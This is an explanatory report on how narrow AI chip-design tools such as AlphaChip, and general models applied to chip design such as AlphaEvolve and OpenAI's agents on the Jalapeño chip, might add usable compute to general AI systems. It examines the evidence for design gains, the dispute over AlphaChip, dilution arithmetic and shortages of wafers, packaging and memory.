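# Compute fungibility: how gains from narrow chip-design AI reach general AI systems

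## How can a tool that only designs chips affect general AI?

Compute fungibility is the degree to which computing capacity gained in one use can serve another, either directly or by freeing other chips. It matters for AI because narrow design tools, which perform only one or a few chip-design tasks, help design some of the chips that train and run general models. General models are AI models that can do a wide range of tasks, including ones that nobody specifically trained them for. A narrow design tool may therefore make general AI more capable without gaining any new abilities itself.

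People who build chips have described this path themselves. In *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues at Google presented a system, later named AlphaChip, that arranges components on a chip. They complained that chips take years to design, so designers have to guess what machine-learning models will look like two to five years ahead. They believed that AI would shorten this cycle and create a "symbiotic relationship between hardware and AI", with each fuelling advances in the other.

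Six years later the idea turned up in a product announcement. On June 24, OpenAI (2026) unveiled Jalapeño, a chip for running language models that it developed with the chip company Broadcom, and described a "flywheel" behind its progress. Better infrastructure makes computing more efficient, and greater efficiency "enables better training and serving, ultimately powering more capable AI models". Better models bring in customers and revenue, which pay for the next round of infrastructure. (Richard Ho, who signed the 2020 paper, now leads OpenAI's hardware programme.)

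Neither statement quantifies the effect. Google's researchers were expressing a hope at the start of a research paper, and OpenAI was promoting a product. Google's system could only place components, whereas OpenAI used its own general models to speed up parts of the design work on Jalapeño. OpenAI's account is therefore much more relevant to what happens once a chip improves than to whether a narrow tool can improve it.

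### What an AI chip does

A chip is a set of electronic circuits on a piece of semiconductor, usually silicon. Neural networks, the programs behind modern AI, consist mostly of multiplications and additions on large arrays of numbers, and an AI chip performs huge numbers of these at once. They are counted in floating-point operations, or FLOPs, each of which is one arithmetic step, such as a single multiplication. Compute is the amount of such calculation available to train, run or experiment with AI models. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* estimates that the top five designers had together delivered about 20 million AI chips by the end of 2025, about half of them from Nvidia.

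AI chips vary in how many kinds of work they can do. *How AI Chips Are Made*, a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, distinguishes graphics processing units (GPUs), which handle parallel mathematics fairly generally, from chips tailored to one kind of workload, such as Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs). According to *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), special-purpose hardware tends to outperform general hardware, but it suits fewer uses and is harder to change after deployment.

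AI chips do two kinds of work, training and inference. In training, software runs through a large body of data and adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs improve. For the largest models, this occupies thousands of chips for weeks. Inference is running the finished model, for instance to answer a user's question. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) divides language-model inference into two stages. During "prefill", the system processes the user's prompt, and the speed of the chip's arithmetic is the limit. During "decode", it produces the answer piece by piece, and the limit is more often how fast the chip can fetch data from memory.

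A count of FLOP therefore does not fully describe a chip's value. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity for agentic inference, in which models work through long tasks in many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year while compute capacity grew 2.6-fold.

Developers connect thousands of chips in data centres, and all the AI chips that one organisation owns or rents make up its fleet. Each chip uses roughly a kilowatt at full load, about as much as a microwave oven. Where electricity is the limit, performance per watt (the useful AI work done per unit of electrical power) matters most, because raising it lets an owner do more work with the same power.

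### How engineers design a chip

Design starts with a specification, a document that sets out what the chip must do. Engineers then plan the architecture by dividing the chip into modules for calculation, memory and control and deciding how data will move among them. Next, they describe the chip's logic in a hardware description language such as Verilog. Software called a synthesis tool converts that code into a netlist, which records the circuit's components and the connections between them but not their physical layout.

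A chip-design tool can affect general AI through the physical layout of chips. Placement assigns each component a position, and routing draws the wires. A modern chip has dozens of blocks, and the ones that Mirhoseini and colleagues worked on contained up to a few hundred macros (large components such as memories) and millions of standard cells (small logic gates). Engineers judge a layout by its power use, its performance (how fast the circuit runs) and the area of silicon it covers. Short wires save power and make the circuit faster, but components that sit too close together leave no room for the wires. Teams of experts can spend weeks placing the components of one block.

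Verification runs alongside these stages. Engineers simulate the circuit with a testbench, a program that feeds it inputs and checks its responses, and use formal methods to prove mathematically that parts of it behave as intended. Simulation alone misses many errors. *LLMs in Digital EDA* (Youngman, Sestito and Prodromakis, 2026) cites a test of circuit code written by language models in which 44.2% of the designs that had passed their testbenches then failed a formal check. *LLM for EDA in Front-End Design* (Xu, Li and Schlichtmann, 2026) adds that a small misreading of the specification becomes harder to trace with each stage it passes through undetected, because it later appears only as a low-level symptom.

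Tape-out is when designers send the finished design to the factory, which for nearly all leading AI chips belongs to the Taiwanese company TSMC. An error not caught before tape-out can force a new round of design and manufacture, which Youngman and colleagues say costs millions of dollars and takes several months. Designing a cutting-edge AI chip normally takes a year or longer, according to IAPS, though OpenAI reported nine months for Jalapeño.

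A narrow design tool takes over part of the chip-design process. Google's 2020 system placed only the macros and left the standard cells to an older method. Mirhoseini and colleagues suggested extending the same approach to architecture, logic, synthesis and verification, so several narrow tools could conceivably cover most of the process between them.

### What makes compute fungible

Fungible things are interchangeable, as banknotes are. Compute is less fungible than money, and owners who want it to be fungible have to plan for it. In Patel's *Satya Nadella — How Microsoft is preparing for AGI*, Microsoft's chief executive said the company wanted "fungibility of the fleet", so that the same data centres could be used for training, generating data and inference. Microsoft therefore held back from building a great deal of capacity around one generation of chips, because later generations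 need different power and cooling. Location also limits fungibility, since European rules on where data may travel mean that a data centre in Texas cannot simply handle European customers' requests.

Compute is directly fungible when an owner can switch the same chip from one job to another, such as a GPU from answering questions to training a model. It is indirectly fungible through displacement, when a specialised chip takes over one job and frees general chips for another. Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) points out that OpenAI did not design Jalapeño for training and still depends heavily on Nvidia and others. Jalapeño would therefore have to bring about "better training" indirectly, perhaps by taking over inference from Nvidia chips that can then train models, or by earning money to buy more of them. When OpenAI calls Jalapeño "fungible", it means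 only that the chip copes well with both prefill and decode and with changing model designs.

Chips also vary in how specialised they are. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that users could probably adapt some inference chips, such as Amazon's Inferentia, to training without much effort. Other chips may be little use for training because they run operations in an inflexible order.

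Some in the industry would drop the distinction between training and inference, which may be sensible for running a fleet of GPUs but doesn't make an inference chip suitable for training. Muppidi reports in *OpenAI Executive Explains the Insatiable Appetite For AI Chips* that Peter Hoeschele, who runs OpenAI's Stargate data-centre team, told an audience, "Let's stop talking about training versus inference," and described the company's models as essentially in constant training.

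### The four links

For a narrow design tool to make general AI more capable, four things have to happen in turn:

1. Better design. The tool produces a better chip design than engineers would have reached without it, or an equally good one sooner.
2. More usable compute. The better design leads to more calculation in working data centres, and not only to a better score in a design program.
3. Compute moved to general models. Whoever owns the chips devotes some of the gain to training or running general models, directly or by displacement.
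4. More capability. With the extra compute, general models can do things that they could not do before, or could not do reliably.

Each step between chip design and general AI can lose part of the gain. A tool may beat a weak baseline but add nothing to what a good team achieves. A better circuit does not increase the supply of high-bandwidth memory, which Epoch AI considers perhaps the tightest constraint on AI chip production as of late 2025. A chip owner may use the whole gain to serve more customers. Capability depends on algorithms as well as chips, so researchers also track effective compute, which is compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it.

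Suppose a developer's fleet supplies 100 units of compute, 30 of them from one new type of chip, and a design tool makes that chip 10% more productive. The fleet gains 3 units. If training general models previously used 33 units and the developer gives training half of the gain, training compute rises by 1.5 units, or about 4.5%. It rises by about 9% if training gets the whole gain, and doesn't rise if training gets none. The tool's effect on general AI therefore depends on how the developer allocates the added compute.

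Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity added each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. At that pace, it grows by 10% in a little over five weeks. A one-time 10% gain from improving a single chip may therefore be hard to distinguish from ordinary growth, but a tool that improved every generation of chips would help sustain that growth.

### Two senses of "narrow"

A tool can be narrow in what it can do or in what its output can affect. The two are easy to confuse, and Google's placement system illustrates the difference.

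In what it can do, the system that Mirhoseini and colleagues described is about as narrow as AI gets. It receives a netlist and some data about the manufacturing technology. Its only possible action is to put the next macro on one cell of a grid, which is never larger than 128 by 128. It earns nothing until the last macro is in place, and then it receives a score:

score = −wirelength − 0.01 × congestion

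Here wirelength estimates how much wire the layout needs, and congestion measures how badly wires crowd the busiest parts of the chip. A limit on density rules out placements that pack components too tightly. The researchers cared about power, speed and area, but they used these stand-ins because the commercial software that measures those can take hours per layout, and the system needed hundreds of thousands of practice examples. The setup contains no language and no information about the world beyond the chip.

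The score used to rate a layout doesn't measure anything about AI, so it can't show how far the effects of a good layout will spread. Mirhoseini and colleagues tested their system mainly on blocks from Google's TPUs, but they described the method as applicable to any chip. Using it to lay out a washing machine's controller would not affect general AI, while using it equally well on a TPU could affect every model trained or run on the finished chip. The tool can only design layouts, but how far their effects reach depends on the chip and what its owner does with it.

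A tool that only designs chips can contribute to general AI even if those chips are specialised, because a specialised chip can be used to train a general model. *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* observed in 2018 that chips were becoming more specialised while researchers were building increasingly general learning systems.

A narrow chip-design tool will not draft a persuasive message or plan a cyberattack, but its narrowness does not obviously restrict the models that use its chips. If the four links hold, does keeping the tool narrow limit what AI systems as a whole can do?

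## How much have AI tools improved the design of AI chips?

Google and OpenAI have both taken AI chips to tape-out after using AI on parts of the design. How much the AI improved the chips is harder to determine because the companies report different things: shorter wires in some blocks of a TPU, engineering time saved, or the performance of a whole system to which AI contributed an unknown amount. The answer also depends on what the AI tool is compared with. Even a tool that outperforms human engineers adds little if the company could have bought ordinary software that did the same job.

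### AlphaChip

AlphaChip, Google's placement tool, is the narrowest of these systems and has been used in production the longest. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* compares it to AlphaGo, the company's Go-playing program. AlphaChip treats laying out a block as a one-player game in which each move places one macro.

AlphaChip learns the game by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward. At each turn, a neural network takes in the circuit's connections, the positions of the macros already placed and the next macro to place. It assigns a probability to each available cell of the grid, and the program uses these probabilities to pick a cell. Training then adjusts the network to make moves that led to good scores more likely. Because the only score comes at the end of the game, the program gets little information about which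 moves were mistakes.

Pre-training, or practising on other circuits first, reduces the work needed for each new one. Google trains AlphaChip on blocks from earlier TPUs, such as memory controllers and data buffers, before running it on a current block. *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) reports that on Ariane, an open-source processor, AlphaChip took 48 hours without pre-training to approach the quality it reached in 6 hours with it.

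Google taped out TPU v5e with 10 AlphaChip layouts in August 2020, TPU v5p with 15 in September 2021, and Trillium, its sixth-generation TPU, with 25 in October 2022. It also used seven in Axion, a general-purpose data-centre processor. According to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind opens up AlphaChip*, AlphaChip's layouts had 3.2% shorter wires than those of human experts in v5e, and 6.2% shorter wires in Trillium. The experts were Google's own TPU physical design team, which made them a demanding baseline.

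Those percentages are averages for wire length. Google DeepMind says the layouts led to higher-performance chips, but its announcement gives no figure for speed or power, and a saving in one block is a smaller percentage of the whole chip. The averages may also cover only blocks where the TPU team preferred AlphaChip's layout to its own, in which case they overstate what the tool would achieve on a randomly chosen block.

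### The dispute over AlphaChip

Google's researchers published their method in *Nature* in 2021. They wrote that in under six hours it produced layouts as good as or better than human ones in power consumption, performance and area. Specialists in chip-design software have argued about that claim ever since.

Igor Markov, a former University of Michigan professor, set out the critics' case in *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* (2024). He complained that the *Nature* paper withheld critical steps of the method and most of the inputs needed to reproduce its results. He also thinks that older methods work better. One of these is simulated annealing, in which a program makes random changes to a layout and keeps those that improve the score. To avoid getting stuck, it also accepts some changes that worsen the score, but does so less often as the run goes on.

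Communications of the ACM's *Updates Spark Uproar* reports that one critic, Markov, put the time for macro placement at about 32 hours with Google's released code, 12.5 hours with annealing and three minutes with a commercial tool from Cadence. Another critic, Patrick Madden of Binghamton University, found that Google's approach needed 35% more wire than RePlAce, an academic program, when averaged over 18 chip designs. Moshe Vardi of Rice University said that outsiders could not verify Google's claims because the company had not published results on public benchmarks. The magazine asked Google for such results and did not get them.

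Goldie and her co-authors replied that much of this criticism rested on a faulty experiment. A group at the University of California, San Diego, had tested the method in 2023 without pre-training it, which they compared to judging AlphaGo on a version that had never seen a game of Go. They also objected that the group had used 26 processes to collect training data where Google used 512, stopped training too early and chosen circuits for older manufacturing technologies. *Nature* investigated Google's paper and in 2024 published an addendum upholding it. Google had also run a blind comparison with commercial software in May 2020, in which AlphaChip beat one leading product by 13 blocks to 4, with 3 ties, and another by 15 to 1, with 4 ties. Licence terms prevented the company from publishing the details.

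Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean were defending their own invention. They point out that Markov worked for Synopsys, which sells competing tools, and that the San Diego experiment's senior author had helped create RePlAce.

The San Diego group has since repeated its experiment with most of these complaints in mind. *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023, later revised to cover developments up to November 2025) starts from the pre-trained version of AlphaChip that Google released in 2024. The group gave it up to twice the recommended number of training rounds, raised the number of collecting processes to 256 and added designs for 7-nanometre technology. The main comparison covered three circuits, each in three manufacturing technologies. The group fully wired every layout in commercial software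 to measure the results that engineers care about as well as AlphaChip's own score.

Annealing gave shorter wires than AlphaChip in seven of the nine cases, but AlphaChip did better on total negative slack, which adds up how late signals arrive, in six. Cadence's tool had the shortest wires in eight cases. Human experts beat AlphaChip overall in five of the six cases on the two larger circuits. RePlAce's wires ranged from 3% longer than AlphaChip's to 25% shorter, so Madden's average is less favourable to Google than any of these newer results. The methods differed much more in computing time. For one circuit, AlphaChip used about 21,500 processor-hours, annealing about 900 and Cadence's tool fewer than 3.

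Cheng and colleagues also checked whether AlphaChip's score predicts the quality of the finished circuit. They took 30 layouts of Ariane that already scored well and compared their ranking by score with their ranking on the final measurements. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, the agreement was 0.40 for wire length and 0.32 for power. It was less than 0.1 for timing, so among good layouts of this circuit, the score barely predicted how fast the circuit would run.

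The San Diego results don't refute Google's figures for TPUs, since the researchers had no TPU blocks to test. Google can pre-train AlphaChip on its own earlier designs, and it recommends that other users do the same with theirs. (When the San Diego group tried this with variants of Ariane, the results were worse than with Google's pre-trained version.) Adoption also counts in Google's favour. The TPU team is responsible for a multi-billion-dollar project and, by Goldie and colleagues' account, took a long time to trust the tool, yet it used more AlphaChip layouts in each generation. AlphaChip has probably been useful to Google. But it is unknown how much better TPUs are than they would have been with the best commercial placer, and the only direct evidence is a blind test from 2020 that nobody outside Google can check.

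Researchers working on placement in 2026 still see human layouts as a target. In *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?*, Chen, Xue and colleagues (2026) write that reinforcement-learning tools often fall short of experts because they learn mainly to shorten wires. Experts also consider things that are hard to put into a formula, such as avoiding awkward notches and dead space between macros. The team, from Nanjing University and Huawei, therefore derived the reward from finished expert layouts. The program treats each layout as a sequence of moves and learns to prefer the expert's position for a macro to a random one. After learning from 50 layouts of one circuit, it placed that circuit about as well as the experts had. One version of the learned reward was much less accurate on a circuit very different from the training example.

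Chen and colleagues used public test circuits and did not run AlphaChip. *EGGPlacer* (2026) describes the computation needed to train, adapt to new circuits and explore layouts one move at a time as a major challenge for approaches like AlphaChip's. It uses a diffusion model, the kind of AI best known for generating images.

### AlphaEvolve

Google's AlphaEvolve can work on almost any problem, provided the solution is a program that a computer can run and score. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes the system as a loop around the company's Gemini language models. The system builds a prompt from earlier attempts, and Gemini proposes changes to the code. Automated evaluators run and score the new program, and the results go into a database. An evolutionary algorithm then chooses what goes into the next prompt, favouring successful programs as starting points for new ones.

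Google gave AlphaEvolve a Verilog description of a TPU circuit that performs arithmetic for matrix multiplication. Engineers had already optimised the circuit heavily, but AlphaEvolve found bits that it could remove without changing the results. Google put the new version into an upcoming TPU after it passed correctness checks.

A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported that the company was regularly using the system to optimise the next generation of TPUs. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, said that the system had proposed a circuit "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google built it directly into the chip. Neither announcement gives figures for the area, power or time these circuits save.

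Google does give figures for several of AlphaEvolve's other results, but most of them concern software.

| What AlphaEvolve worked on | Reported result | Is it chip design? |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic circuit for a TPU | Fewer bits; no figure for the gain | Yes |
| Next-generation TPUs | Regular use; no figure for the gain | Yes |
| Matrix-multiplication code for Gemini | 23% faster, cutting Gemini's training time by 1% | No |
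| FlashAttention code, used in many language models | Up to 32.5% faster | No |
| Scheduling of jobs in data centres | Recovers 0.7% of Google's compute worldwide | No |
| Rules for what to discard from a cache, a small fast memory | Found in two days instead of months | Google does not say whether the cache is in hardware |

AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide large matrix multiplications into smaller ones. This sped up one kernel, a small piece of code that a chip runs over and over, by 23%, but cut Gemini's training time by only 1%. The overall gain was small because the kernel took up only about a twentieth of the training time, going by those two numbers.

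The scheduling result is easier to relate to general AI than AlphaChip's shorter wires, because Google measured it in compute across its whole fleet and had used the new scheduling rule for more than a year by May 2025. The gain came from assigning jobs to existing machines more efficiently, so it isn't evidence about chip design, but it is good evidence that a general model can increase a company's usable compute.

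### Jalapeño

OpenAI used AI more widely in designing Jalapeño than Google did in either of these cases, and it has published more about the finished chip. In August 2026, OpenAI reported that Jalapeño did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt at peak throughput as Nvidia's GB200 or GB300, depending on which of three openly available language models it ran. It also finished responses 1.7 to 3.6 times as fast. OpenAI calculated work per watt by dividing each chip's output by its official power rating, which is 700 watts for Jalapeño, 1,200 for the GB200 and 1,400 for the GB300.

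The tests used InferenceX, a public benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis, whose staff watched some of the runs in OpenAI's laboratory. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) confirm those runs in *OpenAI Jalapeño* but note that OpenAI supplied all the numbers. Each test had a single long prompt and a shorter answer, which is easier to tune for than the long, many-step tasks of AI agents. They also consider it somewhat unfair to compare Jalapeño with Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200 and GB300. Its real competitor is the newer Rubin, which uses the same advanced type of memory and was starting to reach customers. Jalapeño still produced more output per megawatt than the best public results for Rubin, and about the same output per dollar.

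Jalapeño appears to be a very good chip, but it is unclear how much of that is due to AI. The closest available evidence comes from OpenAI, which told SemiAnalysis that AI assistance reduced the area of the chip's matrix engine by 10% and that of its vector units by 8%. The matrix engine does most of the arithmetic for language models. Both reductions are relative to OpenAI's own initial version of each block. OpenAI also said the AI-assisted blocks were faster and used less power, but did not specify the test conditions.

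A 10% smaller matrix engine can't account for most of an advantage of 50% to 90%. Even if the engine filled the whole chip, shrinking it by 10% would make room for only about 11% more matrix hardware. TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño* points to decisions about the chip's architecture and memory, and Shan and colleagues emphasise that OpenAI designed the hardware and software together and kept data close to the circuits that use it. AI may have helped with some of those decisions, but OpenAI has not said how much.

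AI also affected the benchmark results after the chip was finished. OpenAI's engineers used its Codex coding tool to write much of the software that runs language models on Jalapeño. The AI-written code ran 1.5 to 1.8 times faster than human experts' code on selected parts of one model. Shan and colleagues saw throughput on the same chip more than double in under two weeks at some settings. A benchmark result from August therefore reflects the quality of both the chip and its software.

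The project's speed is just as hard to attribute. OpenAI says that AI enabled its team to get from initial design to tape-out in nine months. In its June announcement, it had described the nine months as running "from design to production", which is a longer process. The count starts with the first RTL, the code that describes the chip's logic, according to ServeTheHome's (2026) coverage of the company's talk at the Hot Chips conference. By then a team would normally have settled much of the architecture. Shan and colleagues count from mid-2024, when OpenAI began hiring the team, and get about 16 months to tape-out in November 2025.

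According to Tom's Hardware, designing such a chip from scratch usually takes 18 to 24 months. A nine-month design would save at least half of that time, and a 16-month design would save between a tenth and a third. Part of the saving may come from Broadcom's reuse of large amounts of its own logic from one custom chip to the next.

In Futurum Group's *Jalapeño in Nine Months*, OpenAI's Richard Ho says engineers started "hundreds" of AI agents to work on verification, saving area and timing closure, which means adjusting a circuit until every signal arrives on time. Ho says this was less straightforward than using AI to write software. His account makes it plausible that AI saved a good deal of time, because verification and timing closure both involve long cycles of testing and correction. But no published comparison isolates how much AI contributed to the schedule or the chip's performance.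 To measure that, OpenAI would need something like a second team designing to the same specification without AI, which no company is likely to pay for.

### Architectures found by AI

If Jalapeño's advantage comes largely from its architecture, an AI that could invent better architectures would matter more than one that improves layouts. Sankaralingam (2026), a researcher at Nvidia, argues in *Computer Architecture's AlphaZero Moment* that such systems now exist. He estimates that a well-funded company seriously considers only 50 to 100 structurally different designs per chip generation. He proposes an "idea factory" in which language models would generate thousands of candidates a week and test the best ones in increasingly realistic simulations.

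In his introduction, he promises evidence that automated systems find architectures two to three times better than human-designed baselines, but the experiments section contains no such comparison. It reports whether a language model can solve problems that human architects have already solved. The model, Claude Opus 4.5, received descriptions of problems from 95 recent research papers with the solutions removed, and made five attempts at each. Another language model judged 471 of the 475 proposals to be workable, and 232 of them matched the published solution.

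That is an impressive result if the judging was sound, but Sankaralingam is careless with his numbers. He calls 471 out of 475 a 95% success rate, when it is 99%, and an earlier section describes the same kind of test with 165 attempts and a much lower share of exact matches. A workable idea is also still far from a chip that runs twice as fast. The experiments stopped at computer models and simulators, and Sankaralingam does not report building any of the proposed designs. His forecasts are more modest than his introduction. He gives a 65% chance that within two years somebody will take a novel architecture from specification to tape-out with minimal human help, and a 55% chance that automatically designed chips for AI inference will deliver more than twice the performance per dollar of human-designed ones.

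One of his examples shows why simulation may not settle such questions. He criticises the whole industry for failing to build separate hardware for the prefill and decode stages of inference, which he says could have raised throughput by a factor of 1.8 to 2.5. OpenAI's engineers considered separating the stages and decided against it. The balance between prefill and decode shifts during the day, so chips reserved for one stage can stand idle while the other has a queue. Shan and colleagues think separation can still be worthwhile where demand is large and predictable. The better architecture therefore depends on how customers will use it, which a simulation has to assume.

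### Better chips and faster design

AI tools can improve a chip or shorten the time it takes to design one, and the evidence for shorter design times covers more of the process. AlphaChip takes hours to produce a layout that may take people weeks or months. Sankaralingam cites an AI agent, Design Conductor, that turned a brief list of requirements into a small processor design, ready for tape-out, in 12 hours. The published measurements of AI chip quality show only that wires are 3.2% to 6.2% shorter in some TPU blocks and that two Jalapeño components are 8% and 10% smaller. These gains are worthwhile in an industry that spends so much on chips, but they are far short of a twofold improvement.

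Faster design lets a company release a chip earlier, or keep the original date and use the extra time to improve the chip by trying more designs. The company can also base the chip on more recent AI models, as Mirhoseini and Goldie hoped in 2020. But design is only part of the wait. OpenAI taped out Jalapeño in November 2025 and planned to start deploying it by the end of 2026, and Shan and colleagues expect most of the output towards the end of 2027. On that schedule, more than three years will pass between the first hiring and volume production, and AI might have saved some months.

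AlphaChip is the only narrow design tool among the systems here that have contributed to manufactured AI chips. AlphaEvolve and OpenAI's agents are general models that engineers applied to chips, so we can't infer from their successes what a company could achieve with narrow tools alone. Google DeepMind offers one comparison, from mathematics. AlphaTensor, an earlier system that specialised in finding faster ways to multiply matrices, had improved the method for four-by-four matrices only in binary arithmetic. AlphaEvolve found a better method for complex numbers, where the previous record dated from 1969.

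In placement, however, generality seems to bring no great advantage. A computer can calculate a clear score for each placement, and in the San Diego tests, Cadence's placer and simulated annealing mostly produced shorter wires than AlphaChip, though both are at least as narrow. General models have contributed to jobs that involve reading and writing code, such as revising circuits, verifying them and programming the finished chip. A chip designer who gave up general models would probably lose little in placement but considerably more in those other jobs.

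## How much extra computing does a better chip design yield?

Most published gains from AI in chip design concern one part of a chip, such as the wires in some blocks of a TPU. The gain across the owner's whole fleet is usually much smaller, because the rest of the chip and the fleet are unchanged.

### The dilution formula

Suppose that one part of a job takes a share s of the total time, and an engineer makes that part g times faster. The part now takes s/g, so the whole job saves:

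saving = s − s/g = s(1 − 1/g)

If one part of a job takes 20% of the time and becomes twice as fast, the whole job takes 10% less time. Even making that part infinitely fast would save only 20%. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, and the same arithmetic works for power or chip area.

The formula also gives the kernel's share of Gemini's training time, since AlphaEvolve made the kernel 23% faster and shortened training by 1%. With g at 1.23, 1 − 1/g is 0.187, so the share was about 0.01/0.187, or 5%. Google presumably rounded the 1%, so the true share could be from about 3% to 8%.

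*Defying Moore*, an article in Communications of the ACM about manufacturing processes for AI chips, applies the law to several parts at once:

overall speed-up = 1 / (s₁/g₁ + s₂/g₂ + s₃/g₃)

The three parts are operations limited mainly by arithmetic speed, by memory bandwidth (the rate at which data arrives from memory), or by delays within the chip. On Nvidia's A100, an AI chip from 2020, arithmetic-limited operations took up 73% of the training time for BERT, an early language model, and 14% for DLRM, a model that recommends products or content. According to the dilution formula, doubling the speed of the arithmetic circuits would shorten BERT's training by about 36% and DLRM's by 7%.

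### Illustration A: shorter wires

Google has not published how much power AlphaChip's 6.2% shorter wires save in Trillium, so this illustration assumes that wires use 30% of the power in the blocks AlphaChip placed, that those blocks use half of the chip's power, and that a wire's power use falls in proportion to its length.

saving = 0.5 × 0.3 × 6.2% ≈ 0.9% of the chip's power

The result isn't very sensitive to the assumptions. If AlphaChip had placed every block and wires used half of all the power, the saving would still be only 3.1%. Cooling and networking equipment also draw power, so the percentage saving for the whole data centre is smaller. But shorter wires might let the designers run the circuit faster, which the illustration leaves out.

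### Illustration B: a more efficient chip in part of a fleet

Suppose a data centre is limited to 100 megawatts of power, and its chips do one unit of work per megawatt. The owner then moves 20 megawatts to chips of a new design that do 1.5 times as much work per watt.

total work = 80 × 1 + 20 × 1.5 = 110

The fleet does 10% more work, which is more than the dilution formula gives, because the owner still uses all the power. If the owner wanted only the original 100 units of work, the new chips would need 13.3 megawatts instead of 20. That would save 6.7% of the fleet's power, which matches s(1 − 1/g).

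The 1.5 is the low end of what OpenAI reported for Jalapeño against Nvidia's chips. The 20% is invented, but a new chip rarely takes over a whole fleet. *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* (Friar, 2026) describes Jalapeño as one option alongside hardware from Nvidia, AMD, AWS, Cerebras and others, with OpenAI matching each workload to the system that suits it.

Only part of the 10% would be due to AI. If AI tools had contributed a tenth of the new chip's advantage, they would have added 1% to the fleet's work.

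### The scarce input

The result in Illustration B depends on the owner being short of power rather than chips. A Jalapeño is rated at 700 watts and one of Nvidia's GB200s at 1,200, so even at 1.5 times the work per watt, a Jalapeño would do about 12% less work. If the owner had a fixed number of chips, replacing a fifth of its GB200s with Jalapeños would therefore reduce its output by 2.5%.

How much extra computing a better design yields depends on which input the owner or the industry runs out of first. These inputs include wafers, the discs of silicon on which a factory makes many chips at once, and advanced packaging, which joins the finished pieces of silicon to stacks of high-bandwidth memory. TSMC sells this packaging under the name CoWoS.

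| If the limit is | The design must deliver more work per | A change that helps |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Watt | Shorter wires, less movement of data |
| Wafers | Square millimetre of silicon | Smaller circuits |
| Advanced packaging | Finished package | Faster circuits in the same package |
| High-bandwidth memory | Gigabyte of memory | Number formats that use fewer bits |
| Money | Dollar | Any of these, if it lowers the total cost |

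Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* names wafers, packaging and memory as the three main bottlenecks in making AI chips, and says all three have been in tight supply since 2023. None had eased by late 2026.

TSMC's factories could not meet demand for wafers. According to *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive C.C. Wei asked cloud companies whether they would have enough electricity. They told him they had planned their power supply five or six years earlier, and that silicon from TSMC was the bottleneck. In September, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported that the company's two most advanced processes were still in short supply. TSMC expected 2027 to be tighter still, according to 박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박[종합]*. The company has historically increased capacity by a mid-to-high single-digit percentage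 each year. New factories will help slowly. TSMC's second Arizona factory is due to start production in the third quarter of 2027, and an extra one in Taiwan in the first half of 2028, according to 张 (2026), in *台积电法说会*.

Packaging capacity was at least as scarce. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said that capacity was "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth", and he welcomed a competing packaging technology because it would meet some of the demand. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* reports that delivery times for packaging equipment had grown to eight months.

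SK Hynix, which supplies Nvidia, warned in October that the memory shortage could persist through 2030. Reports differ on how much of the company's output is already committed. *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* (Ganglani, 2026) mentions long-term agreements for more than half of its capacity in 2027 and 2028, while *RAMageddon is ready to rage on through 2030* (Schoon, 2026) describes its capacity as sold out through 2029. Either way, a chip designer who needs more memory than planned will struggle to buy it.

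The evidence on power is more mixed. Some owners clearly lack powered buildings for their chips, and Ganglani lists delays in data-centre construction among investors' worries. But TSMC said in October that demand exceeded supply even after allowing for electricity, construction and its customers' finances, and that it had sent a team to the United States to check. TSMC had an interest in saying so, since chip shares were falling at the time, but it is also spending $60 billion to $64 billion on equipment and factories in 2026, which would be an expensive mistake if customers couldn't power the chips.

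Money may be the next limit. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected in June that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. They would then have to borrow, raise money from investors or draw on savings to keep growing at the same pace.

So the shortage in late 2026 was mainly of manufactured parts. A layout that saves power is still valuable to an owner whose data centre is full. An owner with spare power but too few chips gets a lower electricity bill from it, and perhaps slightly faster chips if the cooling allows.

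### When memory is the limit

Suppose AI tools shrink a chip's logic so that TSMC can cut 5% more chips from each wafer. Each chip still needs the same amount of high-bandwidth memory. If memory makers cannot supply more, the world's total output of AI chips does not rise. The chip designer saves money by buying fewer wafers, and TSMC can sell the spare wafers to other customers.

Memory also limits what a finished chip can do. *Defying Moore* estimates the effect of moving a chip from a 12-nanometre process to a 3-nanometre one. (The numbers name manufacturing generations, and smaller numbers are newer.) Circuits become about 6.7 times as dense and 2.2 times as fast. The same area of silicon can therefore do 14.5 times as much arithmetic, but data arrives from memory no faster than before.

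For a workload like a large language model, the article assumes that arithmetic takes 64% of the time, memory bandwidth 26% and other delays 10%. The whole job then runs at most 2.9 times as fast. Even with infinitely fast arithmetic, the 26% spent waiting for memory would cap the speed-up at 3.8. The model is, if anything, optimistic. It correctly predicted the A100's speed-up over its predecessor on one of six standard tasks and overestimated it on the other five.

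That estimate covers training and inference together. During the decode stage of inference, where memory is often the main limit, a better arithmetic circuit helps even less.

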